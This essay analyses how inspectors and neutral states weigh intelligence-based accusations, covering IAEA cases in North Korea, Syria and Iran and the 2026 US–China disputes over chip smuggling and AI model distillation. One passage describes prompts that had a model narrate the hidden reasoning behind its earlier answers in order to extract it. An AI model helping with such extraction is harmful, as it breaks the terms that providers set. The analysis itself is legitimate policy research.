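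UN investigators looked into yellow rain in 1981 and 1982 but could not visit the sites of the alleged attacks, and they reached no firm conclusion. When Iran accused Iraq of using chemical weapons in March 1984, however, it let UN experts in while victims were still in hospital and an unexploded bomb lay on the ground. Laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun in the samples the experts brought back.

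## How international inspectorates use national intelligence

In 1984 Iran told UN experts where to look because it was the victim and wanted them to see the evidence. A government that is hiding something gives no such help, so inspectors often learn of a secret site from a national intelligence service, which may be the source that other states trust least.

*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton 2014) describes national intelligence and international inspection as complementary. Intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating, while an inspectorate can investigate on site because states accept it as legitimate. A neutral state then has less need to trust the accuser, provided the inspectors' conclusion rests on evidence the accuser did not supply.

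### Keeping the proof secret

During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that could have helped convict war criminals. Serbian leaders learned from the photographs that they were being watched, and they went back to dig up mass graves and scatter the remains. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this kind of problem a disclosure dilemma. A state wants to incriminate the violator, but it is harmed when its targets adapt to what it reveals. Withholding sensitive details reduces that harm but gives other states less reason to believe the accusation.

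Carnegie and Carson argue that states can share intelligence with an international body instead of publishing it or staying silent. The body needs a "confidentiality system", their term for rules and secure facilities that limit who sees the material. It checks the intelligence and publishes only its conclusions. After the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal adopted such procedures, American officials who had long resisted handing over secret evidence began to share it, which helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organizations have some process for handling sensitive information.

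In the earlier example of the secret file on a training run, if showing the file to discreet inspectors cut the harm of disclosure from 35 points to 10, governments with files between 20% and 70% in strength, half of the total, would show them instead of hiding them. This gain depends on neutral states believing the inspectors' account of what they read.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied intelligence sharing with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They collected new data on intelligence states had disclosed to the agency and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

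The second finding is harder to interpret than the first. The agency began to rely more on outside information after the 1991 Gulf War. In the same few years, the Cold War ended, South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, and Argentina and Brazil opened their programmes to inspection, so suspected facilities might have become rarer even if the agency had leaked everything. Fewer suspicions could also mean that states were hiding their facilities better.

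The data on sharing are incomplete too, because they omit disclosures that remain secret. Carnegie and Carson's replication data draw on IAEA documents, CIA files, the US National Archives and two research archives in Washington. American disclosures are probably easier to find in these sources than Russian or Israeli ones.

Even with a confidentiality system, states may have other reasons to withhold intelligence. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, and kept them to itself. Protecting sources is one explanation. Carnegie and Carson offer another in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. They argue that publicity can weaken the rules by showing how often states break them and by making violators look more threatening to their neighbours. A government worried about this would share its evidence only if it expected the inspectors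 to deal with the violation quietly.

### Why inspectors depend on tips

Before 1991 the IAEA mostly inspected what governments had declared. It had visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre for years. The head of the inspection team, quoted by the Washington Institute, says inspectors discovered after the Gulf War that they had been seeing only three or four buildings of a very large site, and that Iraq had done most of its secret development work in an area they had never entered.

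Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined the four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the Security Council had given inspectors exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Baker found no case in which the IAEA's ordinary procedures were the first to detect a facility. Almost all of these cases involved states that had not brought into force the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA might do better where the protocol applies, but inspectors would still need information to decide which sites to visit.

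Baker also concludes that a tip is usually only suggestive, because the accused state can dismiss it as disinformation. The agency needs firmer evidence before it can confidently accuse a state. It has the right to demand a "special inspection" of a suspicious site but rarely does so, because states expect it to already have credible evidence of a violation.

Inspectors can take the simpler step of asking the accused government for an explanation. Syria told the agency that one material was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. A detailed explanation is more useful to a neutral state than a plain denial, because inspectors can check it and a guilty government has to invent one that fits records it may not know the agency has.

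### North Korea's waste sites, 1993

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985. Two years later, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the United States saw it begin building a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. IAEA inspectors did not arrive until 1992. North Korea told them it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams.

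The inspectors wiped surfaces in the North Korean plant with cloths and had laboratories analyse the dust. One form of plutonium slowly decays into the element americium. Reprocessing removes the americium that has already formed, so the amount that has built up since shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The dust indicated at least three separations in different years. North Korea's declaration was therefore wrong, but the inspectors could not tell from the dust how much plutonium was missing.

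American satellite images showed two undeclared sites in North Korea that appeared to hold waste from nuclear reprocessing, and signs that the country had tried to disguise them. In February 1993 Hans Blix, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, showed the images to the agency's board of governors in a closed session. In a resolution adopted without a vote, the board, which included China, called on North Korea to admit inspectors to both sites within a month.

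North Korea objected that the agency was using intelligence from a hostile country, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. China had accepted an earlier request for access, but in April it voted against the board's decision to report the case to the Security Council, which was the next step towards punishment.

Inspectors never got to examine the sites properly, so nobody outside North Korea knows whether the American interpretation was right in every detail. The images probably persuaded board members partly because inspectors had already used dust from North Korea's own plant to show that its declaration was false. Without the dust, the board would have had only American pictures of covered ground and disguised buildings to go on, though it needed those pictures to know which buildings to ask about.

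### Syria's reactor, 2007 to 2026

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's Deir el-Zour province. The United States said nothing officially until April 2008, when it released photographs taken inside and outside the building. American officials said the building was a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help, while Syria said it was an ordinary military building.

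Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, complained that nobody had told the agency about the building before the bombing, when inspectors could have examined it. They made one visit, in June 2008, after Syria had removed the wreckage and put up a new structure. Their samples contained chemically processed uranium particles that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely.

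In May 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building in Syria was "very likely" a reactor. The next month its board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, for a resolution that found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against. After three years of work, inspectors had backed the American claim with a finding of their own, but half of the board still declined to support the resolution.

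Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024. On 17 July 2026, Syria's new government wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to declare a hidden site (Hürriyet Daily News' *Watchdog finds 'tons' of nuclear material in Syria*). Inspectors who visited in August found 73 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium metal (Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour*, 2026). The agency also excavated al-Kibar, and its current head, Rafael Grossi, said the work there "validates the long-standing evaluation" that Syria had been building a reactor in secret (Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*).

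The International Atomic Energy Agency had earlier written that the building at Deir el-Zour in Syria was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. Its later confidential report, described in ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), established that the Assad government had failed to report a reactor under construction, a plant for making fuel and a fuel store. The agency's board voted unanimously on 9 September to end the investigation (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear activities*).

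Russia and China sit on the board, so they joined the unanimous vote. They did not have to admit they had been wrong in 2011, because the resolution closed the case and rewarded a cooperative new government. In its statement on the day of the vote, Iran condemned Israel's attacks on Syria in the first of its main points (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026).

The new Syrian government had its own motives. In August, its foreign minister said he expected the board to close the file on Syria's non-compliance (Karacaoğlu and Karaahmet, 2026, *Suriye'nin Deyrizor ilinde devrik rejimden kalma "birkaç ton nükleer madde" bulundu*). Like Gorbachev with the Krasnoyarsk radar, he could blame earlier leaders for the violation. An admission that does the speaker so little harm would be weak evidence by itself, but 73 tonnes of uranium metal would be very hard to fake.

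The reactor's purpose remains less certain than its existence. In 2008 American agencies had only low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for extracting its plutonium. In 2026 Grossi said that this type of reactor was very efficient at producing material for weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). His statement describes the reactor's capability rather than its purpose, and the new Syrian officials denied any military intent.

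### The warehouse at Turquzabad

In September 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had stored equipment and material from a secret nuclear weapons programme in a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. He said Iran was emptying the warehouse and had already removed 15 kilograms of radioactive material, and he urged the IAEA to inspect it at once. Iranian media called the place a carpet-cleaning business. An American intelligence official told Reuters it was full of filing cabinets and paper.

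Yukiya Amano, then head of the agency, replied that it did not take such information at face value. Inspectors took samples at the warehouse in February 2019 and found particles of processed natural uranium. Later analysis also found traces of uranium with an altered composition. Iran could not explain the particles and eventually suggested that a third party might have planted them as sabotage.

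Suppose a neutral state had put the chance that the warehouse once held undeclared nuclear material at 30%, and expected inspectors to find particles in 70% of cases where it had, since Iran had months to clean up, and in 3% of cases where it had not. Finding particles should then raise its estimate to 91%. A state that is very suspicious of Israel might think there is a 20% chance of finding particles in a warehouse that never held such material, mostly because Israeli agents might have put them there. If it shared the neutral state's other estimates, the same finding should raise its estimate only to 60%. Sampling makes the accuser's honesty less important, but a state that thinks the accuser could have tampered with the site will still discount the result.

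The particles could not confirm everything Netanyahu said, because they did not show how much material had been in the warehouse or that Iran was still working on a weapon in 2018. In May 2025 the agency concluded that Iran had used the warehouse until 2018 to store nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment left over from a programme that ended in the early 2000s. This supported his claim about storage but made it seem much less urgent.

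The IAEA board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Russia and China again voted against, and Iran conceded nothing. The agency had changed its position most. It declined to endorse Israel's claim in 2018 but later rejected Iran's explanations as not technically credible.

### Forged documents

Iran has long said that documents used against it are forgeries. The most important set, which the United States obtained in 2004, appeared to describe Iranian research on nuclear warheads. For years, the states that supplied documents would not let the International Atomic Energy Agency give Iran copies of many of them. Even an innocent government would have struggled to disprove documents it could not examine, so Iran's failure to do so was weaker evidence against it than it seemed.

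The agency responded by looking for support elsewhere. In November 2011 it reported that more than ten states had supplied information, which it had compared with open sources, purchasing records, interviews and its own inspections. It judged the information credible overall because the technical details, names and dates were consistent. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons research effort until the end of 2003, and reported no credible signs of such work after 2009.

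Ten suppliers of intelligence, like Powell's four sources on mobile laboratories, may not be independent of one another. An inspectorate should therefore ask each supplier how it obtained its information, but intelligence services are reluctant to answer. Hibbs (2012) notes in *Intel Inside* that a state may also degrade photographs before handing them over, which makes them harder to authenticate. Even a well-protected inspectorate may receive little more than an edited summary.

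Leaks further damage the credibility of intelligence. In November 2012 the Associated Press published an apparently Iranian graph showing calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield, leaked by officials of a country that wanted to stop Iran's programme. Hibbs thought that the IAEA had probably already seen and evaluated the graph. Two physicists soon pointed out a large mathematical error in it. The error gave Iran a reason to dismiss evidence that had other support, although scientists make mistakes and an error does not prove forgery.

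The IAEA has caught forged intelligence before. In early 2003 the United States gave it letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. One carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, told the Security Council in March that the documents were not authentic. According to his memoir, *The Age of Deception*, inspectors had by then followed up every intelligence lead they received and found nothing, but the United States still invaded Iraq.

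That episode should make a neutral state more willing to believe the agency when it confirms a claim. If inspectors endorsed every tip, their endorsement would add nothing. ElBaradei had shown, at some political risk, that they could reject a claim from the agency's most powerful member.

### Inspectors as spies

Accused governments also fear that inspectors will collect secrets unrelated to the agreement. Iraq had good reason to fear this in the 1990s. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which was responsible for disarming Iraq after the Gulf War, borrowed experts and eavesdropping equipment from governments. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work as cover for intercepting Iraqi military communications. By then American and British aircraft had bombed targets in Iraq, including the security services that protected Saddam Hussein.

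Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, often to keep them away from things it was hiding. The accusation was partly true, and UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. Its replacement, UNMOVIC, employed inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from states but refused to give them any in return.

A one-way rule stops inspectors from becoming informants, but governments can still read their reports. On 13 June 2025, the day after the board's vote on Iran, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. No public evidence shows that inspectors supplied targets, but a government deciding whether to admit them could easily conclude that doing so would make an attack more likely. A year later, Grossi told the board that the conflict had harmed the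 system of nuclear inspections (IAEA, 2026).

### Dependence on a few suppliers

The International Atomic Energy Agency officially calls its approach "information-driven", meaning that it uses many sources to look for undeclared activity. Russian diplomats call it "intelligence-driven" and, according to Hibbs, worried that bad information might give the United States and its allies a pretext to interfere in countries friendly to Russia. In 2012, Iran's ambassador accused Western countries of wanting a way into the national security affairs of developing states. Perhaps a dozen states, led by Russia, declined to endorse the agency's plans that year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012).

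Their complaint has some merit even if every tip is true. Suppose a country with a good intelligence service has 20 rivals and 20 allies, and five states in each group are cheating. It sends the inspectors tips about four of the cheating rivals and none of the cheating allies, and the inspectors confirm all four. Anyone who judged by their findings would think that a fifth of the rivals cheat and none of the allies do, although a quarter of each group cheats. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge this problem. A state that can choose when to share intelligence can influence whom inspectors examine, and no confidentiality system will prevent that.

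A confirmed violation is still a violation, even if the government that supplied the tip chooses which states to report. This bias matters more when inspectors find nothing, because a clean record may mean only that no government with good intelligence on that state wanted to report it.

Inspectorates can reduce their dependence on national intelligence by collecting more evidence themselves. Since the 1990s the IAEA has used satellite images, many of which it can now buy commercially. It sends dust samples under code numbers to laboratories in several countries, so that a laboratory does not know whose sample it is testing and no single government controls the result. The test-ban organization went further and built its own network of sensors, so it could look for the alleged Chinese explosion without asking the United States for data. Baker sees no obvious equivalent of telltale nuclear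 dust for AI, so inspectors of data centres would have to rely on other physical evidence and on records.

Rival states can also supply tips about each other. If the American and Chinese intelligence services both reported to the same AI inspectorate, each would have a reason to expose what the other overlooked. Countries friendly to both might still escape attention.

### The missing intelligence on COVID-19

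When the World Health Organization tried to find out how the COVID-19 pandemic began, it had no right to inspect and no established channel for receiving secret intelligence. Its panel of outside scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured a natural jump from animals to people, but that the panel could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident.

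In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that covid-19 was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one. In March German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80% to 95%. The World Health Organization's advisory group said it could not evaluate such assessments because it had not been given access to the intelligence behind them.

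A scientific panel could reasonably set that intelligence aside, because its authority depends on showing how it reached its conclusions. A neutral government could give the assessments only a little weight, because American agencies disagreed with one another and the CIA had admitted that its own confidence was low. The agencies might have had sources in China to protect, but they could have briefed a few panel members privately. They had an excuse not to, because there was no established way to keep such a briefing secret.

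China withheld more basic evidence. The group said it had asked for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold at markets in Wuhan, and information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories, but it did not receive them. Even if Western governments had shown the group everything they knew, it would still have needed the Chinese records to check that information.

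## American and Chinese claims about AI training in 2026

No international body inspects AI training, and no treaty limits it. When the American and Chinese governments accused each other's companies in 2026, the disputes were therefore about American export rules and the terms on which companies sell access to their models. These disputes are the closest so far to an accusation of an undeclared training run, but a neutral state could accept every alleged fact and still find that nobody had broken a rule it had agreed to.

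### DeepSeek's chips in Inner Mongolia

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, the most advanced made by the American company Nvidia. American export controls bar Blackwell shipments to China. The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and expected the company to remove technical traces that might reveal them. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official declined to say how the United States had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

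The public therefore had only one anonymous official's word. An anonymous official loses little if a claim proves false, and listeners can't add the claim to an agency's track record if no agency has publicly endorsed it. The official had also explained in advance why there might be no traces to find, so, as at Lop Nur, finding none would do little to disprove the claim.

The claim had some support. The Information, an American technology publication, had already reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips, and AFP described reports that thousands of Blackwell chips had reached China after smugglers dismantled them in third countries. Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems farfetched", though Nvidia has a reason to say so because it wants to sell more chips to China. Outsiders don't know whether the official and The Information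 relied on the same source.

The alleged route offers a better test, because chips that passed through third countries should have left invoices and customs records there. If the United States knew which countries were involved, it could have asked their governments to check their own files, so they would not have had to trust American ones.

American officials were then arguing over whether to let Chinese firms buy the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip. Trump had agreed to the sales in December, but shipments had stalled. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that firms willing to violate export controls would also break the conditions on chips they bought legally. Supporters of exports could have concluded instead that the ban was failing to keep chips out anyway. Because the story might have helped either side, foreign governments could not tell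 which side the official was on.

DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised "overstretching the concept of national security" but did not say whether the chips were there. Embassy staff may not have known, so their failure to deny the claim is weak evidence for it.

DeepSeek released the model, V4, on 24 April. Gordon (2026) reported in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that V4 had "full support" from the chips of the Chinese company Huawei, but a company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another. McGuire pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that DeepSeek's technical report did not name the chips used to train V4, although its report on an earlier model, V3, had named the chips used for that model.

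Suppose a neutral state initially puts the chance that DeepSeek used Blackwells at 50%. It thinks DeepSeek would be 90% likely to leave its training chips out of its report if it had used the banned Blackwells, and 60% likely if it had not, since it might also want to avoid embarrassing Huawei by admitting that it had trained on older Nvidia chips. The omission then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the state's estimate to 60%.

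In the same article, another expert, Michael Horowitz, wrote that DeepSeek had "likely" trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells, but gave no reason. Horowitz, McGuire and the anonymous official might all be repeating a single claim rather than confirming it independently.

### The advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made a much more detailed accusation in a signed joint advisory (2026). It names six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Some news reports listed fewer. For example, the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) named four.

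The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from American models to train their own. The companies allegedly evaded American restrictions by sending requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies. They also allegedly saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). This could expose reasoning that the provider meant to keep hidden.

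In the Global Times report *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) objected that the advisory "provided no evidence". The advisory does provide many details, some of which outsiders can test.

| Statement in the advisory | Who could test it | What a test could show |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-2025 DeepSeek had distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to train its R1 and V3 models | Anyone | The dates are wrong, because both American models came out later |
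| DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million omits the cost of distilled data | Anyone, in part | DeepSeek's report shows what the figure covers, but not whether there was any distilled data |
| Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 | Outsiders, indirectly | Similar answers from the two models would be suggestive |
| The companies used proxies and shared subscriptions | American AI companies, and any auditor they admit | Logs would show the requests, but proxies help to hide who sent them |
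| Distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy | The accused companies | Only their training records could settle it |
| The Chinese government was "likely" aware | The Chinese government | Outsiders cannot see what the judgement rests on |

The dates are clearly wrong. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, such as R1-0528 and V3.1, which NIST, the American standards agency, evaluated in 2025. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, not mid-2025. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled also include gpt-oss-20b, which is an odd example of a restricted capability because OpenAI had published it for anyone to download and build on.

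Although these mistakes do not clear DeepSeek or Moonshot, they suggest that somebody merged lists without checking them. A neutral state may then wonder how carefully the agencies checked the statements it cannot test.

### Other evidence of distillation

Chinese researchers have supplied some of the best independent evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patent applications, which found that several institutions linked to the military had trained their systems on the output of American models. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found similar evidence in dozens of papers published between 2024 and 2026. These researchers had no reason to help the American government. Their papers suggest that the practice is common in China, but are weaker evidence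 that the six companies did it on the scale alleged.

Most of the evidence about particular companies comes from their competitors. Caixin (2026) reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more accounts. OpenAI also complained about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives. Toner (2026), who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told a Senate committee that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese distillation. In their accounts of the six companies, the agencies do not separate what American firms reported from what intelligence services found. If the agencies relied mainly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs, their three signatures are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

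Anthropic could still persuade people by showing those logs to an auditor whom both sides trusted. Every request to Claude arrived on a server that Anthropic controls or rents, whereas a government that alleges a secret nuclear test has to look for evidence in another country. A lawsuit would also have let the accused companies challenge the evidence, but a Chinese specialist told Caixin that American firms chose to lobby rather than sue because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

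The agencies' advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation. The Next Web raised the concern that innocent customers would get worse answers without knowing it. A company could also use altered answers as a further test of whether a Chinese model was trained on its output, much as mapmakers catch copyists by drawing streets that do not exist. It could plant an odd answer, deposit a copy with a third party, and later check whether a Chinese model repeated it. Suppose a model trained on the altered output would repeat the answer 30% of the time, and any other model 1% of the time. A match would have a likelihood ratio of 30 and would raise the estimated probability of such training from 20% to 88%. The company would have to disclose every answer it planted, including those that no Chinese model repeated, because otherwise it could report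 only the lucky matches.

Analysts can also look for similar habits of language in two models, as NSDPI's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) proposes. Such similarities are weaker evidence than a planted answer, because the internet contains a lot of text written by American chatbots, and a Chinese company could have collected it without sending Claude any requests.

### What Washington stood to gain

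The agencies published the advisory about two weeks before Trump and Xi were due to meet. American officials had spent the summer threatening sanctions, and American AI companies would gain if sanctions hurt their cheaper Chinese competitors. The accusation is also a reassuring explanation of Chinese progress. On the day of the advisory, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

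However, the agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, and did not claim that it had ordered anything. This caution makes them slightly more credible, because an accuser that wanted only to do damage would have claimed more.

The agencies' claim about the Chinese government's awareness is also modest. Anthropic made its accusations public in February. In April the State Department sent a formal message for American diplomats to deliver in Beijing, according to Reuters' *US flags DeepSeek, Chinese firms over AI theft allegations* (2026). From then on, the Chinese government would have known at least of the accusation. The agencies would have told readers more by saying whether it knew in 2024.

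### How China, American companies and other countries answered

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026) observed in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that her reply did not address the allegations about particular companies and methods. None of the six companies had responded to requests for comment.

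China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, but it also defended distillation as a normal practice that American firms use too (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The defense gave the ministry an excuse to use if someone proved that the distillation had happened. In Morse and Pratt's experiments, excuses held up better against rebuttal than denials did.

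Part of the American industry agreed with the excuse. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised copying. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. Nvidia has an interest in good relations with Chinese customers. According to Just Security, Microsoft's own security researchers reported in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI, yet Microsoft still signed the letter. A company can evidently believe that the copying happened and still oppose broad restrictions.

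In April the United States tried to persuade other countries directly, with a State Department cable telling its diplomats around the world to raise distillation with their host governments. According to Reuters' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, the cable aimed to warn of the risks of using distilled models and to "lay the groundwork" for possible follow-up. Governments usually answer such approaches in private, so public statements don't reliably show how many were convinced.

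Usage figures give a rough idea of how customers reacted. Chen and Li cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, showing that by early September Chinese models had been used more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row. That run would have begun in the week after the State Department's cable and the release of V4. The customers include Americans and are mostly not governments. They may have believed the accusation and not cared, since a cheap model is just as useful to them even if its maker copied it. A neutral government whose companies depend on such models would lose something by agreeing with Washington, even if it found the evidence convincing.

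### China's counterclaim

On 27 July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) made its own accusation. It wrote on its website that "it is understood that" many American AI companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry did not name a company, give an example or explain how it knew. It added that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, but this shows only that the startups use the models.

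China stood to gain by making sanctions look hypocritical. Reuters' *China says US threatens AI firms over alleged model copying* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures in the same statement.

Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation. This makes the counterclaim easy to believe, but also a weak reply to the American charge. The American agencies complain of evaded restrictions and broken terms of use, and a company that distils R1 with DeepSeek's permission has done nothing similar. To show a double standard, the ministry would need to identify an American firm that had broken a Chinese company's terms.

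The ministry's one argument that outsiders could test was that Chinese models had come out very soon after American ones, which implies that there was too little time to copy them. A company cannot distil a model before it can use it, but successful distillation would also produce short gaps, and the ministry did not say which models it meant. Six weeks later the advisory contained a clear example of impossible timing, since DeepSeek could not have trained the original R1 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released later. Neither the commerce ministry nor the foreign ministry mentioned this in its reported replies. Perhaps nobody had noticed, or officials did not want to discuss individual models.

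CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry flatly denied Chinese distillation while calling the practice widespread in both countries. By September the ministry had reworded its counterclaim to say that "some" American firms had disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models. This claim is more modest and much easier to check, because a firm's disclosure would be public and the firm would have little reason to invent it. In August Meta openly described using distillation for its Muse Glimmer model, which supports the ministry's point that the technique is common but does not show that Meta copied a Chinese model. A neutral state could reasonably ask the ministry to name the firms.

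### Warnings of danger as a form of competition

Chinese commentators have applied the same suspicion to warnings that AI is dangerous. Ma Jihua and Li Yuhua did so in response to American executives who wanted everyone to slow down. In June, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) had already accused the United States of "threat inflation" that serves American industry and strategy.

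People's Daily Online relied mainly on an investigation by the magazine Wired. It found that Build American AI, a group linked to a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, had offered influencers about $5,000 for each TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. People's Daily Online calls this an extension of the official American message, but does not show that any official took part. The group also praised American AI and wanted it to win, so its campaign was hardly a warning about the technology. The campaign is good evidence that part of the industry pays to spread fear of China, but poor evidence that people who fear AI itself are insincere.

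A suspicious reader can take both as signs that American companies want China to slow down while they carry on themselves. Almost any American statement about AI would fit that interpretation, so no single statement could do much to confirm or refute it.

American officials have sometimes made the suspicion more plausible. In 2025 NIST compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and reported security weaknesses in the Chinese models. Foreign researchers could repeat many of these tests, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. But the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results by saying "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A foreign government that read only his remarks might have thought the tests were advertising. People's Daily Online later cited the evaluation as part of the campaign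 against Chinese AI.

The White House also included a safety warning in its April complaint about distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said copying could strip out safeguards meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai described his memo as an attempt to keep access to advanced AI aligned with American interests. Whether distillation removes safeguards can be tested, and American agencies could make their answer more credible by running the same tests on distilled American models, such as Muse Glimmer, because a result that embarrassed an American company would be hard to dismiss as salesmanship.

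Confirmation by a foreign laboratory would also help. Chen and Li cite a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release. Without such access, even an ally must take an American finding about a new American model largely on trust.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

In its reply to the advisory, China's commerce ministry said that Trump and Xi had already agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. After the two leaders met later in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Either government could use these to raise an accusation before publishing it, but the other would still have to decide whether to believe it.

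If American officials had evidence that a Chinese laboratory was deceiving the Chinese government, they could share it privately, without forcing Chinese ministers to defend the laboratory in public. This would also establish a date by which the government certainly knew of the evidence, which the September advisory left vague.

The channel might do more for trust if each country used it to report its own failures. If the United States reported that an American model had broken into computers, the report would embarrass an American company, so Chinese officials would have more reason to believe it than another warning about DeepSeek. They might still suspect exaggeration if the same message asked both countries to slow down. A report that asked for nothing and gave Chinese researchers enough detail to reproduce the model's behaviour would be harder to dismiss as a competitive move.

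## What outsiders can check about AI training

An accusation of an undeclared training run contains several claims, some of which a neutral state can test without trusting the accuser. For example, it can buy a satellite photograph of the alleged data centre, but the photograph will not show what the chips inside are computing. The table divides such an accusation into five claims, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

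| Claim | Traces | What a state could hide or fake | What a doubter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large data centre exists at this site | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines, heat | It could build underground or inside another kind of facility | Satellite images |
| It holds certain chips | Sales and customs records, serial numbers, power use | Smugglers could forge paperwork, and similar buildings can hold different chips | Suppliers' records or a visit |
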